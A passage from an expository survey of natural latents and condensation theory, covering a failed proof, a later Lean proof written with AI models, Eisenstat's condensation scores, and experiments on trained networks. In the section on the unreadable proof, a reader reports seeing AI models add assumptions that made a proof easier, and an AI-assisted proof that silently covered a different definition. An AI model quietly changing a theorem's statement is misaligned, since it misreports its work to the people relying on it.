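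In exact cases, one can always remove the noise from a stochastic natural latent and keep a deterministic one. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that the same is true of approximate cases, and in April 2025 they offered a prize for a proof. People later proved that there is a constant C, the same for every distribution, such that if a latent's three stochastic errors (one for mediation and two for redundancy) add up to ε, some deterministic latent has errors that add up to at most Cε. A comment on *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025) described a case where only the first binary digit of a latent carries much information about the observations and the later digits are mostly random, so discarding them does little harm.

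### A proof that failed

Four months later, Wentworth and Lorell announced their own proof, with a constant of 9, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025). For the mirror and the goosebumps, it went roughly as follows:

1. Replace the temperature with a new one, drawn at random from those that fit the state of the mirror. The skin then reveals nothing about the new temperature to someone who has seen the mirror.
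2. Improve the latent until no error can fall without another rising.
3. Merge all values that give the same prediction about the mirror. This would probably leave two values, one for temperatures at which the mirror fogs and one for the rest.

They expected the theorem to be the foundation for nearly all their later work on natural latents. One reader who had feared that the approach was stuck took the theorem as proof that deeper progress was possible.

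Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then worked through the proof, hoping to improve the constant. After about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw in the first step. Wentworth and Lorell had argued that drawing a new latent could increase the errors only by a limited factor. Their argument used an approximation that works when the ratio of two probabilities is close to 1, and they tried to meet that condition by scaling both probabilities down. But scaling 0.3 and 0.2 down to 0.0003 and 0.0002 shrinks their difference without changing their ratio, which is still 1.5. Gillen and Harwood found a case in which the error grew more than tenfold, and with Lorell's help they found cases showing that it can grow without limit.

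Wentworth and Lorell had found similar counterexamples in their own computer searches but had dismissed them as numerical errors. After checking the new ones, they thought it over 80 per cent likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. This was too pessimistic. The theorems about matching and translation don't use the flawed step, and *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) shows that the step holds for a different measure of error. The original measure can become arbitrarily large when one distribution gives a tiny probability to something that is likely under another, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds 1 bit.

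In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Gillen (2026) describe how they tried for several months to prove or refute the conjecture for the original measure. In their searches over observations with two or three possible values, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. They took this as fairly strong evidence that the conjecture was true.

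Harwood and Gillen's most promising line of proof started from latents that always exist. A constant latent has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is all the information that the two observations share. A latent that copies one observation has no mediation error, and its only redundancy error is the uncertainty about it that remains once the other observation is known. The conjecture would follow if every stochastic latent's error were at least some fixed fraction of the smallest error among these latents. A reader showed that this bound fails in general, using two strings of 200 random bits that agree on the first 100 and are independent on the rest. The shared half is an exact natural latent, with no error, but the constant latent and both copies each have an error of 100 bits. Harwood and Gillen had no promising approaches left, and guessed that an automated theorem prover might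 settle the question within a year or two.

### The proof in Lean

Seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell released a proof of the conjecture after about a month of work with AI models. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and gave a constant of 1,771. Other people, also working with AI models, soon cut the constant to 698 and later to 96. Lorell's experiments had suggested a true value of around 1.838, close to Harwood and Gillen's figure, but a reader then gave a lower bound of 1.948. The best possible constant is therefore between 1.948 and 96. The numerical searches had correctly indicated that the conjecture was true, but they had missed the worst cases.

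Carol's coin shows why the size of the constant matters a great deal. If the stochastic latent is the exact chance of heads, it has no mediation error. But someone who has seen one batch of 1,000 tosses gains about half a bit of information about the chance of heads from the other, because doubling the data makes the estimate more precise by a factor of √2. This error occurs once for each batch, so the three errors total about 1 bit, and the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 1,771 bits, or 96 with the better constant. The two batches share only about 3.9 bits of information, so a latent that always takes the same value has a total error of 3.9 bits. A constant of 2 would give a bound below that, but with a constant of 96 the theorem can be informative only when the stochastic errors total less than about 1 per cent of the information that the observations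 share.

Claude Opus 5, an AI model, found that a stricter version of the theorem is false. That version requires the deterministic latent to explain the link between the observations at least as well as the stochastic one, and allows only the redundancy errors to grow by a constant factor. In the counterexample, X is a fair coin toss, Y is a report of X that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the stochastic latent reveals X one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank.

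| Latent | Mediation error | Total redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 0.526 bits | 0.005 bits |
| Constant | 0.531 bits | 0 |
| Any other deterministic latent | varies | at least 0.469 bits |

The constant latent slightly exceeds the limit on mediation error, and every other deterministic latent has 100 times the redundancy error of the stochastic one. If the stochastic latent revealed X one time in a million, the factor would be a million, so no fixed factor works in every case. The theorem in Lean still holds because it concerns the sum of the errors, and the constant latent's sum is barely higher than the stochastic one's. Stochastic natural latents can mix two options in any proportion, while deterministic ones are limited to one option or the other. The reader who wanted the stricter theorem then examined a weaker version that might be true.

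### A theorem without a readable proof

Lorell didn't write the proof out in prose because it seemed too ugly to show people, and hadn't gone through its inner workings closely. Some readers therefore asked whether the AI models had proved the right statement. One reader shared this concern in general, having seen models add assumptions that made a proof easier, but could rule it out here. This reader had written a version of the conjecture in Lean without AI before Lorell's proof appeared, and needed only a small amount of extra code to derive that version from Lorell's. The reader also checked the result with a tool that is harder to fool than Lean's standard check, and so didn't have to trust anything an AI had written.

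Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains why such precautions are worthwhile. Lean code is valuable evidence for a theorem, but people need to run some tests on AI-written code before relying on it, and in many recent cases nobody has done so systematically. In one follow-up to Lorell's theorem, a reader used GPT-5.6 to prove a version for any number of observations, with a bound that depends on that number. The reader had looked over the definitions and approved them, but then noticed that the proof covered a different kind of latent from the intended one. The definition required only that all the observations except one together determine the latent, not that each determine it alone. A later version of the proof covers both kinds and everything in between.

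Readers also wondered why such a simple statement had no simple proof. One suggested that mathematicians might be missing some intermediate theory in which the proof would be short, and that the Lean proof could then contain hints of it. The same reader suggested that the conjecture might instead be artificial, so that only equally artificial methods could prove it. Lorell didn't know which was right but hoped that a simpler proof would help. Lorell also expected a proof with a constant close to the true value to be much more informative, because a proof that gives 500 when the answer is 2 probably relies on steps that have little to do with why the statement is true. Another reader promised to spend as long as it took to understand a proof with a small constant.

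Wentworth and Lorell had described this problem in 2025 as the bottleneck in their research. A reader who worked on the later bounds thought it wasn't particularly important to the wider programme, though it made a good challenge. The theorem gives some support to the definition of a natural latent, because it shows that the looser and stricter versions nearly agree when the errors are small enough. Different definitions of a random sequence also agree, but exactly. If the second explanation for the missing proof is right, the way of adding up errors is somewhat arbitrary, and a better measure of error might give a theorem that people can understand.

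## Condensation: matching whole sets of concepts

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents lets us translate one latent variable at a time, but people use concepts at several levels together, such as a street, the town it belongs to and the houses on it. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of *condensation* covers whole systems of latents. Eisenstat scores each system by how efficiently it can be used to answer questions about the data, and proves that two systems with good enough scores must roughly match.

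Abram Demski's review of the theory (2025) explains the score with an imagined information desk. Guests arrive with one or more questions, and clerks look up the answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of the guest's questions. The only aim is to minimize the amount of text fetched. If the notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics both explained differential equations, a clerk would fetch the explanation twice for a guest who asked about both subjects. Moving the explanation to a third notebook with both tags avoids the repetition. Ordinary compression gives no incentive to sort text this way, because it minimizes only the total length, and people usually have to unpack the whole file to answer any question.

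### The conditioned score

In the theory, the questions are random variables X_1, …, X_n, which Eisenstat calls the *given variables*, and the notebooks are latents. Y_A is the latent that contributes to the given variables in the set A. All the latents that contribute to a given variable must together determine it. For a query about a set B of given variables, the *conditioned score* is

score(B) = Σ H(Y_A | every Y_C where C contains A and more),

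where the sum runs over every A that overlaps B. The latents Y_C are "above" Y_A. A clerk who fetches Y_A always fetches them too, so Y_A need not repeat what they contain. The score is never less than H(X_B), the entropy of the answer, and a model is perfect if the two are equal for every query.

Suppose a program draws two red dots and two blue ones. It tosses a coin to choose the left or right half of the screen. In that half, it picks one of four sites as the red centre and one of four other sites as the blue centre. It puts each dot in one of four positions around the centre for its colour. The sites are far enough apart that any dot reveals its centre. The table shows how many bits each of three models has to fetch.

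| Query | Entropy of the answer | A latent for each dot | One latent for everything | Latents for half, centres and positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dot | 5 | 5 | 13 | 5 |
| Both red dots | 7 | 10 | 13 | 7 |
| A red dot and a blue dot | 9 | 10 | 13 | 9 |
| All four dots | 13 | 20 | 13 | 13 |

The last model is perfect. The half contributes to all four dots, each centre contributes to two, and each position contributes to one. For a single dot, the score is 1 bit for the half, 2 bits for the centre given the half, and 2 bits for the position.

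A surplus can arise in two ways. If L stands for all the latents fetched for a query, then

score(B) − H(X_B) = [score(B) − H(L)] + H(L | X_B).

The first part measures information that several latents share and no higher latent explains. If each dot has its own latent, a query about both red dots requires 3 extra bits because both latents store the half and the centre. The second part measures information that the clerk fetches but the answer doesn't contain. If a single latent holds everything, the clerk answering a query about one dot also fetches 8 bits about other dots.

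Neither part can be negative, so both must be zero in a perfect model. Each given variable is then enough to determine every latent that contributes to it, and latents are independent except where latents above them explain the connection.

### How far perfect models agree

Suppose two perfect models of the same given variables have latents Y and Z. Eisenstat proves that for every set A, Y_A and the latents above it are together a function of Z_A and the latents above it, and vice versa.

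Even so, Y_A by itself need not match Z_A. Suppose one model numbers the four red sites in each half from left to right, and another numbers them outwards from the middle of the screen. Site 1 in the first model is site 4 in the second if the dots are on the left, but site 1 if they are on the right, so neither number determines the other unless we also know the half.

The proof resembles the one for natural latents. Let R be everything in the first model that contributes to both red dots. R is a function of either dot alone. In the second model, the latents for the first dot are independent of those for the second once we know the latents that contribute to both. As in the earlier proof, it follows that these shared latents determine R. Repeating this step gives the result for larger sets.

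The *objectivity theorem* (Theorem 6.8 in Eisenstat's paper) covers imperfect models. It bounds how much uncertainty about a concept in one model can remain once we know a chosen group of latents in the other. The bound has two kinds of error term, which come from excluding latents that the translation shouldn't need. For example, to show that we can work out the half of the screen without the other model's red centre, we look only at the blue dots. Any uncertainty they leave about the half is an error of the first kind. We then exclude the blue centre by looking only at the red dots. Combining the two exclusions adds an error of the second kind, which is any dependence between the two groups of latents that their shared members don't explain. Because information can leak into neighbouring latents, the group that gives a good translation is often somewhat larger than the exact counterpart.

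### Natural latents as a special case

Any natural latent Λ gives a condensation in which Λ contributes to every given variable and each X_i is also stored in its own latent. The score for a query about B is H(Λ) plus the sum of H(X_i | Λ) over the variables in B. By mediation, the sum equals H(X_B | Λ), and by redundancy, Λ adds no information to X_B, so the total is H(X_B) and the model is perfect. If the two conditions hold only approximately, the surplus over H(X_B) is the sum of their errors. No latent is above Λ, so Eisenstat's theorem matches Λ directly with its counterpart, and this result is the uniqueness theorem for natural latents.

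The general theory also covers cases like the four dots, which have no exact natural latent. Each dot reveals the half, but the half doesn't explain why the red dots are close together. The half and both centres together explain all the connections, but a red dot doesn't reveal the blue centre. Any three dots do reveal both centres, so the bundle of the half and the centres is a natural latent in a weaker sense, in which the observations still determine it when any one of them is left out. A perfect condensation always yields such bundles, for any group of given variables. Covering these cases requires the looser match, in which a concept corresponds to its counterpart only together with everything above it.

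### Data that no model can condense well

Demski notes that perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, even approximately, and traces this to negative interaction information. The leaking device from the discussion of true names is an example. The key and the power draw are independent random bits, and the radio emits 1 when they differ. Any two of the three bits are independent, so a latent that was a function of each of two bits alone would have to be constant. A perfect model could therefore only store each bit separately. A query about all three would then require 3 bits, but their joint entropy is only 2 bits because any two determine the third.

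A second problem affects the version of the theory that uses strings and program lengths instead of random variables and entropy. In *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, Jeremy Gillen considers a random string in which 70 per cent of the bits are 1s. The intended model has one latent for the 70 per cent and another for each bit. A thousand such bits have an entropy of about 881 bits, but storing each one in a separate string takes at least 1,000 bits, so knowing the percentage doesn't shorten them. Dropping the percentage or lumping bits together would shorten the model, but with lumping, more bits must be read to answer a query about a single one.

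In *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), Demski calls this a blemish and suggests letting different symbols count for different numbers of bits. A 1 in Gillen's string would then take 0.51 bits and a 0 would take 1.74. Eisenstat has a similar remedy, in which the top latent supplies probabilities for the others, but Gillen finds it harder to work with.

### Almost perfect condensation

Perfection requires a single observation to determine every latent that contributes to it, which is unrealistic for most data, such as rolls of a biased die. In 2026 Eisenstat proposed a weaker standard, *almost perfect condensation*, with three conditions:

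- **Size.** The number of latents involved is limited, which keeps the number of exclusions small.
- **Reconstruction.** Any group that contains more than m of the given variables a latent contributes to nearly determines that latent.
- **Independence.** Two groups of latents, each of which includes everything above its members, are nearly independent given the latents they have in common.

How closely two such models agree also depends on whether their latents are *well separated*. Roughly, this means that for any two latents, one contributes to more than m given variables that the other doesn't. If both models are well separated, their latents match one to one. If only one model is, each of its latents matches a group of latents in the other. If neither is, each latent is still nearly determined by a few latents in the other model. Eisenstat writes that such theorems can be proved, but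 wants to know how widely they apply.

Eisenstat's example uses dice with different unknown biases. Suppose someone rolls each of the 45 possible pairs of ten dice 1,000 times, recording only the sums. The biases are the shared latents. Each contributes to 9,000 sums, and any two have only 1,000 sums in common, so they are easy to tell apart. The threshold m has to be at least 1,000, because the sums from a single pair can't show which die has which bias.

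The name "almost perfect" can be misleading, because the score may be poor. For example, if each die comes from a bag with 1,000 equally likely biases, a query about one sum of two dice has to fetch both biases, at about 10 bits each, although a sum from 2 to 12 has an entropy of at most 3.5 bits. A small surplus on every query implies the reconstruction and independence conditions, but the converse requires a stronger form of reconstruction, in which the variables in a query determine all the latents fetched for it.

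Eisenstat acknowledges that the definition is long and contains many somewhat arbitrary choices, such as using one bound for several different errors, and that the dice are rather artificial. Other bounds would also give some kind of agreement theorem. The theorem is therefore robust, but agreement doesn't single out this definition of a good model.

### Trees, random walks and magnets

When observations have positions in space, counting them is the wrong way to decide how informative they are. If the given variables are the colours of points in a picture, a hundred points on one twig reveal less about the shape of a tree than a hundred spread across it. Eisenstat considers using coverage instead, so that a group is large enough if every relevant point is within a certain distance of a member. The theorem still works, but the result depends on the distance chosen. Eisenstat would prefer that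 choice to be approximately unique, but has no theorem showing that it is.

Even with coverage, there is another problem, because the same threshold has to serve two purposes. To match the tree's shape without relying on the latent for a branch, we have to recover the shape from points outside the branch. This works if the branch is a twig, but if it makes up a third of the tree, the remaining points leave us unsure of the tree's shape. The one-to-one match therefore requires a clear gap in scale between concepts, but many scenes have details of every size.

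The same difficulty arises in a random walk, where we can calculate it. Suppose someone takes 1,000 steps, each to the left or right with equal probability. A model can store the position at some middle step, then the position at a step within each half, and so on down to single steps. Whichever steps we choose, the independence condition holds exactly, because the walk after a given step depends on earlier steps only through the position at that step.

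Suppose Alice's model makes its first cut at step 500 and Bob's at step 480. Bob's first latent predicts Alice's only to within about 4.5 places, the typical distance covered in 20 steps. If his finer latents also give the positions at steps 490 and 510, the error falls to about 2.2. A few of Bob's latents together nearly determine one of Alice's, and vice versa, but no single latent of Bob's matches hers. Neither choice of cuts is a mistake, so requiring a one-to-one match would be too strict.

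A harder version of this problem arises in the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. Near the critical temperature, patches in the grid contain smaller patches of the same shape, which contain still smaller ones. Physicists summarize the grid with averages at successively larger scales, and there are several ways to do this. Eisenstat would like the objectivity theorem to show how two such summaries are related, but whether it can is an open question.

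### Why fetch every tagged notebook?

The theorem depends heavily on the rules of the information desk. Demski finds two of them hard to justify except by their results: guests can ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of those questions. If an index could send the clerk straight to a notebook for each *combination* of questions, the best library would contain a separate compressed answer for every combination and have no use for shared concepts. Demski thinks that penalizing storage as well as retrieval might make shared concepts useful again, but nobody has worked out that theory. Condensation's axioms are harder to defend without knowing the result than those of natural latents, whose redundancy condition follows from wanting a guarantee of translation.

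One commenter on the review objected that "perfect" is a misnomer, because a library with one notebook per question is always perfect. This is true when each guest asks a single question, but not when guests ask two related ones, as in the first model of the dots. Another commenter noticed that adding a given variable that never changes makes two otherwise identical models count as different. Excluding such variables would fix this.

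A third commenter asked why condensation gives any hope for interpreting AI systems, when different types of AI may organize information differently. Demski answered that the theorem gives *some* evidence that different minds will organize the same problem in similar ways, because it proves that this happens under certain conditions. The commenter then asked how strong this evidence was, and was pessimistic about mathematical theories for alignment in general. The commenter's impression was that these theories rely on questionable assumptions that make the theorems easy to misread, and leave out something crucial, such as how much computation is required. Demski had already conceded in his review that condensation ignores this.

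The theorem assumes that the agents share a list of given variables. Demski reads these as questions of interest, not raw observations, and adds in *Condensation and Relevance* that the agents must agree that the variables exist but need not agree on every question about them. This is still a substantial assumption, because dividing the world into variables already requires some concepts. According to Demski, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective, because it suggests a universally correct way to represent the world, and wants an account of what agents can share without one. But as Demski points out, the theorem as it stands gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct, up to relabelling.

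### Scores for trained networks

Eisenstat's paper describes what a good model is like but gives no method for finding one. In *Elementary Condensation* (2026), Kirchner tried to compute the score for concepts taken from trained language models, apparently for the first time. The given variables were the words at each position in a short text. Kirchner ran 50,000 texts through a model, recorded its internal activity at the last word, and broke this activity into features in three ways:

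1. A *sparse autoencoder*, which learns a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time.
2. *Principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which the activity varies most.
3. Random directions, as a control.

Kirchner then turned each feature into a yes-or-no concept, tagged it with the positions it shared information with, and measured how many bits the concepts saved compared with storing every word separately.

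In artificial data with seven planted concepts, each present 15 per cent of the time, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86 per cent of the possible saving. It scored best when its features were active in exactly 15 per cent of cases, although that figure was not built into the score. On the openings of children's stories, the sparse autoencoder again did best, with principal components second and random directions last, both in a small model and in GPT-2 small. Its top feature detected "once upon a time there was a".

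The ranking changed when the text was five random words followed by a repeat of the first. The concept to find was which of 50 words was repeated, and principal components scored clearly best. The autoencoder used its four concepts to detect four particular words. Each appears 2 per cent of the time, so together they convey only about 0.56 bits. Four broad splits, each covering a fifth of the words, can convey up to 2.9 bits. A better score can therefore mean that the features have a more suitable form, not that the network has clearer concepts.

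On random passages from the web, no method saved more than about 0.1 bits. Kirchner concludes only that the shared concepts in ordinary text aren't tied to fixed word positions, and suggests using phrases or clauses as the given variables instead. The theorem assumes the variables have already been chosen, but that choice may determine whether there are any shared concepts to find.

These experiments don't test whether good models agree. Kirchner proposes training two autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether their concepts match as the theorem predicts. That would be a useful first test, but both autoencoders would describe the same network. To learn whether a person's concepts can be translated into an AI system's, researchers would also have to compare models that learned separately and show that both score well on the same given variables.
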